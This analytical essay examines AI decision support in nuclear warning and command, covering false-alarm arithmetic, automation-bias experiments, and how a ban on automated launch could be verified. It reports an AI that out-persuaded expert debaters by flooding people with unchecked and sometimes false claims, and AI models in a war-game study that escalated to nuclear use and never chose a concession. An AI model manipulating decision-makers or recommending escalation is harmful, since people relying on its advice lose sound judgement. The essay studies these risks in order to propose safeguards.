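A signed log can show that an officer approved a launch, but not why the officer believed an attack was under way. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw the alarm's reliability rated "highest" on his screen, but he correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

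Petrov gave his reasons in later interviews. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. None of this came from the screen that displayed the warning. He could not have launched anything himself, but the people who could relied on officers like him to judge the warning.

Lin describes an arrangement that would remove such grounds for doubt. Software would process and combine the satellite and radar data, and nobody would see the data before the software sent the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. This arrangement would have a human in the loop, as the pledges require, but the leader would know only what the software reported about the attack.

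Lin thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape at NORAD for a real attack, because a realistic tape imitates everything the sensors would record. That may be too pessimistic, because a program with access to the raw satellite data that exposed the error might have detected that the data didn't match the tape. But its designers would have had to anticipate that its main input could be false.

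### The arithmetic of a false alarm

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of occasions without an attack, but the display leads the leader to believe the rate is 0.001 per cent. The table compares the two false-alarm rates over ten million occasions.

| | Real false-alarm rate (0.1%) | Rate the leader believes (0.001%) |
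|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 990 | 990 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Chance that an alarm means an attack | 9% | 91% |

The last row is the share of alarms that are correct. A leader who would retaliate only if an attack was more likely than not would wait at 9 per cent and launch at 91 per cent. The leader decides in both cases, and the crews receive a valid order from the right person. On a briefing slide, the two rates might appear as 99.9 and 99.999 per cent reliability, which look almost the same.

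A display can give the wrong false-alarm rate without anyone lying, because false alarms are too rare for engineers to measure the rate easily. Software can also influence the leader before any alarm. If an AI summary of a crisis raises the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, an alarm from the same system implies a 91 per cent chance of attack, even when the display gives the correct false-alarm rate.

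The leader in this example applies his own rule to a number he has no means of checking. This could happen even if, as AI Frontiers argues, political leaders have too much confidence in themselves ever to "blindly follow" a machine's advice against their own judgement.

### Comparing a decision with one that nobody made

The influence of advice is the difference between the decision a person makes with it and the one they would have made without it. In a real crisis, only one of those decisions happens. An officer whom the software persuaded to recommend a launch would leave the same signed form and log entries as one who would have recommended it anyway.

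Comparing the order with the advice also does not show whether the advice influenced the leader. Suppose the software recommends a large strike and the leader orders a small one. The leader would appear to have decided independently, but might have ordered no strike without the recommendation. Conversely, a leader who follows the advice exactly may have reached the same conclusion before seeing it.

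A pledge of human control has the same gap, since it doesn't cover what the person would have decided without decision support. Researchers can get around this problem by studying many people, either giving advice to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves, or asking each person for an answer before and after the advice. Both methods measure average influence, so neither can establish what influenced a particular leader's decision on a particular occasion.

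### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In a 1999 paper on automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid did not point out (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations when accurate instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

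The largest test in a military setting is in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds per round.

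Each participant gave an answer, then usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that participants with a moderate background in AI switched their answers after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

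Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. People in the group without advice also had no chance to reconsider, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds anyway. But everyone had to form a view before seeing the advice. An officer whose screen opens with the machine's conclusion may never form an independent view, so advice could have more influence in a warning centre.

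Evidence on people with military training is newer and more limited. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey participants 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cases of following wrong advice made up 3.9 per cent of all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, and 9.0 per cent of the survey participants'.

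Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of those trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The advice was right in about half the trials, so people apparently rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. But the study counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, so many of these rejections may come from people who already had the right answer.

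The cadets' better performance is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain. They knew more about AI than the public sample, took part three years later, and were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds correct compared with 52 per cent. West Point's training may have helped, or the academy may attract people who are harder to sway. Cadets are not serving officers, and no lives were at stake. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, not errors of omission, such as an officer ignoring a real attack because no alarm sounds.

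Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, in a single sentence as extensively tested. This result bears directly on the false-alarm example. The researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues take the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable, but in this experiment the cadets learned nothing about the quality of the advice from the description.

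### Experiments on persuasion

A system that argues its case may have more influence than one that displays a label. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so that the researchers could estimate what people would have thought without the persuasion. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

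The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

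The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It was more persuasive than even the coached debaters, but it did no better than them when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' reply length and speed. These limits reduced the number of factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuasion depended more on how many claims a persuader made than on how many were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

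In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. They gave almost 15 pence more after talking to an AI than after talking to professional fundraisers. The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. This decline matters for elections but hardly at all for a launch decision, because a leader would make it within minutes of hearing the advice.

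These results transfer only partly to nuclear command. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them, whereas a military would presumably ask its software for an assessment. The AI's advantage over humans was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), so expertise may offer some protection. The finding about volume is the most relevant, because a leader with ten minutes can check very few claims. An adviser that can produce dozens of plausible claims faster than anyone can check them will be persuasive whether or not it is right.

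### Simulations without human leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study that attracted wide attention, AI models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. No human took part, so the study did not test how decision support influences the person who decides. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides publicly declared an intention and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice.

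According to Payne, both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of games. The rates of actual nuclear use were lower but still high. AI Frontiers' statement that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time" is therefore misleading.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | Never |
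| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (two games, both through simulated accidents) |

The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model had chosen a severe nuclear option and the simulation raised it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

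GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, a model that seems cautious in tests without a deadline might recommend something very different when a user tells it that time is running out.

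The study contains no evidence that a leader would take such advice. A president might reject an aggressive recommendation, or an adviser might never pass it on. The models were also playing characters in a game they were supposed to win, and developers have since released newer models. To measure influence, researchers would have to put human decision-makers into the same crises, give a random half the model's advice, and compare the two groups' decisions.

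### The case for better decision support

Well-designed software could give the person in charge a sounder basis for judgement. Agahi (2026) gives several examples in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare a heat signal with those of known missiles, or detect faulty sensors.

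The earlier example supports this case. If better software cut the real false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, there would be about 1,000 false alarms in ten million occasions instead of about 10,000. The chance that an alarm meant an attack would rise from 9 to about 50 per cent, so each alarm would deserve more attention. The misleading display, by contrast, changed the leader's belief without any change in the system.

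Rejecting good advice from a decision-support system can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. In 2003, errors in the automated identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute those accidents partly to the opposite problem, an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

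But improving the software can make the remaining errors harder to catch. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen the system be right for ten years has little practice in doubting it. Agahi adds that software may be very good at recognising a launch but still lack the political context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Petrov's first reason for doubt, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, was a judgement of this sort.

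The case is therefore strongest for software that checks sensors and shows the officer what it found, and weaker for software that goes straight to a recommendation, because the officer then has less to judge.

### Safeguards that a state could declare or rehearse

Another government cannot observe influence, but it can ask about the conditions in which people are likely to resist bad advice. A state could promise an independent channel, meaning a second source of warning that uses no machine learning and reaches the decision-maker separately. Petrov had one in the ground radars. Even a crude channel would help. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of attacks, gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of other occasions, and makes its errors independently of the main system. After an alarm from the main system, the leader could draw these conclusions:

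| What the second channel shows | Leader who knows the real false-alarm rate | Leader who believes the misleading display |
|---|---|---|
| No channel exists | 9% chance of attack | 91% |
| Nothing | 1% | 50% |
| An attack | 90% | 99.9% |

If a second warning channel gave no alarm, the misled leader's confidence in an attack would fall from near certainty to even odds. The leader would still hold the false belief about the main system, and so would also need accurate error rates for that system. The second channel would not help if both systems drew on the same faulty data, or if an analyst read the AI's conclusion before interpreting the radar.

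A rival could confirm part of such a promise. Satellites can photograph a large radar, and visitors could watch an exercise in which the crew works with the AI switched off. The rival still could not tell whether the radar's report would reach the leader in a real crisis. The promise would also need to allow software that follows fixed rules, since early-warning radars depend on it.

To address haste, a state could require a minimum deliberation time, such as five minutes between the first full briefing and any launch order. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut decision time to less than ten minutes. Military planners would object that an attacker could exploit the pause, and a leader who feared losing the missiles could ignore the rule. Exercises would show whether crews practise the pause, but not whether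 a president would observe it.

The pause would be more credible if the state could safely wait. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning. Satellites can count silos, so this condition is much easier to check than a rule on how long the pause must last. But giving up the silos is a far larger decision than adopting a safeguard for AI, and few governments would do it just to make the pause more credible.

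Training officers to reject wrong advice is probably the most practical safeguard. Instructors could include wrong recommendations in routine exercises and record how often crews followed them. If officers followed wrong advice 18 per cent of the time, as the public did in the aircraft task, their chance of getting through 20 such cases without a mistake would be 2 per cent. At the cadets' rate of about 8 per cent, it would be 19 per cent. The exercises would also need correct advice that looks doubtful, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

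These exercises could even measure the AI's influence. Suppose 200 officers assess the same simulated false alarm, and a random half also see the AI's conclusion that the attack is real. If 12 of the 100 officers without the AI judge the attack real and 30 of the 100 with it do, the AI's estimated average influence is 18 percentage points. With groups of this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 29. A military would learn a lot about its own displays from such a trial, but a rival would have to trust the reported result or send observers. Officers who know foreigners are watching for gullibility will be unusually sceptical.

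The experiments also support two less demanding rules. A state could limit how much text its software may show a decision-maker and how fast, since the AI in the persuasion study lost its advantage when held to human speed. It could also require officers to record their own assessment before they see the software's advice. Comparing that assessment with their view afterward would give a rough measure of the software's influence, but the first assessment is independent only if no AI has already selected the data behind it.

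## A partly verifiable ban on automated launch, worked through

A ban on automated launch alone is easier to verify than a general pledge of human control. An automated launch path needs equipment, engineers and usually tests, which can leave evidence, whereas software's influence on a leader leaves almost none. The scheme below is an illustration, and its probabilities are invented.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states agree on this text: "No equipment or software may turn warning data into a nuclear launch order unless a person decides, at that time, to issue the order. Neither party will build, test or store equipment for this purpose." The first sentence covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning. A state could keep an automatic system switched off until a crisis, so the second sentence also bans preparations, which inspectors could find earlier.

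Perimetr is a good test of the wording. The text makes clear to both governments that whether such a system is allowed depends on whether the crew in the bunker has a real choice, but it cannot settle whether Perimetr's crew had one.

The ban would not cover warning software or decision support, which makes it less ambitious but easier to accept. In October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces, quoted by Kimball, spoke of AI's potential "for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". A government with such plans would be very unlikely to agree to keep AI out of its whole command system, but it could agree to this narrower ban.

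### Six measures and their price

The parties would first exchange one-page declarations. Once a year, each could then visit one of the other's launch centres, chosen at short notice, and watch the crew rehearse with and without a valid order. At declared sites, the host would fit a simple two-key circuit from a batch that both sides had sampled, and attest to the software running there. It would also deposit hashes of its test-launch records, and its rival could ask to see a few of the records themselves. Both states would keep spying on each other, and a standing commission would discuss anything odd.

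| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss | What secrets it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Later budgets, contracts or training that contradict it | A false statement that nothing contradicts | Few, if it gives rules and no locations |
| Demonstration | A trigger left switched on; a crew that does not know the procedure | A trigger that is switched off; any route the host does not show | Crew speed; console layout |
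| Attested equipment | A changed program or swapped circuit at a declared site | Undeclared computers; a forbidden function in the program first declared | How often the host updates its software; part of what counts as an order |
| Sealed logs | A test launch without a recorded approval; later rewriting | Orders nobody recorded; a machine that signs with an officer's key | Timing of exercises; how long approval takes |
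| Intelligence | Unexplained receivers, flight tests, engineers who talk | A small program on an existing network | None that the host agrees to; an accuser may have to reveal its source |
| Consultation after incidents | Explanations that conflict with other evidence | A well-prepared lie; anything that happens too fast for talks | Faults, false alarms and how crews handled them |

Demonstrations, attestation and logs cover only what the host has declared, so intelligence would have the best chance of finding a hidden route. Those three measures would still make such a route harder to build. A state that could not put a trigger in a declared launch centre would need separate receivers, separate tests and more people who might reveal the scheme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar effect for doctored chips. A hardware manufacturing specialist told the researchers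 that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's design.

The same paper suggests another measure, borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Its inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. A state building new launch centres could allow similar visits before it installed any secret electronics. Visitors would learn little about codes or software, but they would see how thick the walls are, which could help an attacker.

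### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose one party is cheating. In any year, visits have a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, logs 5 per cent and intelligence 10 per cent. If the three sources are independent, the chance that none of them exposes the violation in a given year is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 19 per cent. The chance that none of them exposes it in five years is about 35 per cent, so the chance of detection over that period is about 65 per cent.

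Those odds might deter a government from cheating, but they assume that it uses a route that all three sources cover. A careful cheat would choose the route with the least coverage, so, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, a scheme's overall chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest part. In this case, the government would build the trigger outside the declared system, where visits and logs would not cover it, and would face only the 10 per cent chance of detection by intelligence.

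The calculation also treats each year's chance of detection as independent of earlier years, but a trigger may go undetected this year for a reason that will still apply next year. Suppose half of all hidden triggers are small programs that a few trusted officers run on existing networks, and no source will ever detect them. Each source's yearly chance of detecting the other half is double the earlier figure, so its average across all triggers stays the same.

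| Case | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 19% | 65% | 88% |
| Three sources, half of triggers undetectable | 18% | 44% | 49% |
| Hidden route, intelligence only | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| Hidden route, half of triggers undetectable | 10% | 34% | 45% |

A shared blind spot hardly changes the one-year figures, so a short trial of the scheme would not reveal the problem. Over ten years the difference is large, because the chance of detection can never exceed 50 per cent. Such blind spots are likely, because the same officers might be coached for the visits and sign the logs, and strict secrecy within a small unit would keep a violation hidden from spies as well as inspectors.

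All these figures are for a trigger that stays in place for years. If a state installed one at the start of a two-week crisis, even three independent sources would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it before the crisis ended. Daley similarly argues that a scheme that detects a forbidden AI training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The ban on building and storing the equipment helps a little, because a state that obeyed it in peacetime would have to build and install the trigger within those two weeks.

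### What an alarm would mean

Honest parties would set off alarms too. A technician might break a seal while replacing a faulty part, or an urgent software fix might change a hash. Suppose this happens to 10 per cent of honest parties each year, and 5 per cent of parties cheat. Out of 1,000 yearly assessments, 50 would be of cheating parties, and about 9 of those would produce an alarm. The other 950 would be of honest parties and would produce 95 alarms. Of the 104 alarms, 9 would come from cheating parties, or about 9 per cent.

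An alarm still nearly doubles the estimated odds of cheating. A government that had put the chance of cheating at 5 per cent would raise it to 9, while one that had put it at 50 per cent would raise it to 65. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same broken seal, but they would probably want to respond very differently. Years without an alarm would not reassure anyone much. Five in a row would lower the first government's estimate only from 5 to 3 per cent. Over five years, an honest party would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

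The parties could try to improve these figures in several ways. The table assumes that the three original sources contribute equally to the false alarms.

| Design | Cheats flagged in a year | Honest parties flagged in a year | Chance that a flag means cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scheme | 19% | 10% | 9% |
| Twice as many sources of the same quality | 34% | 19% | 9% |
| A flag only when two of the three sources agree | 1.2% | 0.3% | 15% |
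| A flag only when consultation fails to explain the alarm | 11% | 1% | 37% |

Doubling the number of sources would catch more cheats but would not make each alarm more convincing. Requiring two sources to agree would eliminate nearly all false alarms, but it would also miss nearly all cheating. The real result could be worse because false alarms can share causes. For example, one urgent repair might break a seal, change a hash and show up in satellite images, producing three reports that look like independent evidence of cheating.

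Consultation does best here, assuming it clears 90 per cent of honest parties and wrongly clears 40 per cent of cheats. Those rates would be hard to achieve without some access to the equipment. Even at those rates, almost two out of three remaining accusations would be false.

The parties would therefore need to agree on the order of steps to take after an unexplained alarm. For rules on large AI projects, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with requests for clarification, then moving to focused investigations and more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, the inspecting side could demand that the other party switch off its computers during the investigation. The early steps suit a launch system well enough, since an accused state could offer an extra visit or open more log entries. But no nuclear power would switch off its launch computers because a rival had found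 a broken seal.

### Proposals for verification packages

Published proposals include many of these measures but rely more on building confidence than on inspection. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable near-term goal. They would consider extending it to every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states could not evade it by calling a system conventional. Their ban would presumably cover a nuclear-armed underwater drone that steers itself to its target, such as the Poseidon that Russia is reportedly developing. The illustrative ban on automated launch would allow that drone if a person ordered its launch.

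For transparency, Su and colleagues propose national declarations on AI in nuclear forces, perhaps endorsed by the UN Security Council, and hotlines for incidents involving AI. They think a hotline could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. Their package does not include inspectors. Where states refuse to limit a technology, Su and colleagues would regulate behaviour instead, as the 1972 Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea did.

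Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, comes closer to verification. He wants regular reports on AI in nuclear operations and independent auditors to check that militaries follow best practice. He also calls for technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He does not say who the auditors would be. Auditors from the country being audited could see secret equipment, but its rival would have to trust them, as with a fail-safe review. Foreign auditors would be more convincing to the rival but would see much less.

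Inspectors might also check how a state tests its software without examining the software itself. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the State Department, arranges possible measures on scales that run from a statement by one official to an agreement among many states. The scale for testing ends with common standards that inspectors verify. Engineers in the study believed that states could be open about such standards without revealing sensitive methods. Checking how software is tested would work better for warning software, which the illustrative ban doesn't cover, than for finding a hidden trigger.

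Wehsener and colleagues saw considerable obstacles to a full arms control regime, partly because it was unclear whether rules should apply to the technology or to its uses. A ban on automated launch avoids some of that difficulty because it restricts a specific use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which draws on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, also favours small steps. Its policy options include explicit limits on AI in launch-related functions, a dedicated testing regime and incident reporting. Participants doubted that an inspectorate like the IAEA would suit AI, since private companies develop most of it and its risks are harder to define than those of nuclear weapons.

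*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more ambitious scheme of six "largely independent" layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One layer uses security features inside AI chips, and two use external devices that monitor data traffic or physical signs such as power use. These three need much more research. States could start sooner on the other three, which are whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering.

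That redundancy would not carry over to launch systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months and involve large numbers of people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, any of whom might have noticed a violation. A handful of engineers could build a launch trigger, and it would run on ordinary hardware. The paper bases its optimism on physical inspections, which can often replace technology that is not yet ready. Inspections help much less with nuclear command, where access is what the host least wants to give.

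### How one measure can undermine another

The most serious objection to a combined scheme is that adding measures may leave both sides less secure. Daley describes a cycle in which a host that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials on the other side use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage. The cycle could easily be worse in nuclear command than in the AI training he writes about, because evidence of compliance is harder to separate from secrets.

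If every launch centre attested daily, after a year the rival could see how often each site restarted its computers and, by comparing the answers with satellite images, guess which bases had trouble. The host might then offer to attest only once a week. The rival would worry about the six days in between and ask for more visits, and the host would conclude that it had been right to suspect spying.

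Some measures also weaken others. A government that asks for the log entry for 14:05 reveals that it detected something at 14:05. After enough requests, the host would know what foreign sensors can see and could plan a violation around their limits. A list of declared sites shows a cheat where inspectors will look. An accusation based on a spy's report may expose the spy, so a government might withhold its best evidence and complain about a broken seal instead. Each new source of evidence also produces false alarms, which opponents of the agreement could present as proof of bad faith.

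Daley suggests testing such doubts before they become political. The parties would agree in advance on a list of possible cheating methods, and a panel they both trusted would measure how often each one succeeded. The panel would publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep the methods secret. A senator who said that a hidden relay made the ban worthless would then have to account for how often the tests had detected one. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, developing and testing verification methods for two decades before negotiators adopted them. Daley thinks AI is developing too fast for that timetable, though launch equipment often stays in service for longer than two decades.

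He would also let the host check what inspectors had collected, but he expects these steps only to slow the cycle. Researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six small verification tasks, but these are far from a scheme that must withstand a hostile state.

A narrow agreement could do more to contain the cycle by fixing the amount of access in advance. The parties might allow one visit and ten log requests a year for ten years, with no right to ask for more. Both governments would have to accept when they signed that some doubts would remain unresolved. The rival could hide what its satellites had seen by mixing one real request with nine for random times. The host would learn little from the ten requests, and most of the entries it opened would be dummy entries. This would protect both sides' secrets, but it would use nine-tenths of the requests on random times.

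Governments would suspect each other without the scheme too. A government that relies on a pledge alone can still hear rumours of a rival's automatic system, and it has no agreed way to ask about them. A broken seal at least raises a specific question, which the accused state can try to answer. How much this helps depends on whether both governments want the answer to be innocent. If one of them is looking for a reason to abandon the agreement, it will find one in the scheme within a few years.

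The objection is strongest against attesting to complex software and visiting back-up command posts, because these measures would expose the most and improve detection only modestly. A first agreement could leave both out and keep the declaration, the two-key circuit, the logs of test launches and the commission. Each side would then have to rely on its own intelligence to find a hidden back-up system, as the United States did with Perimetr.
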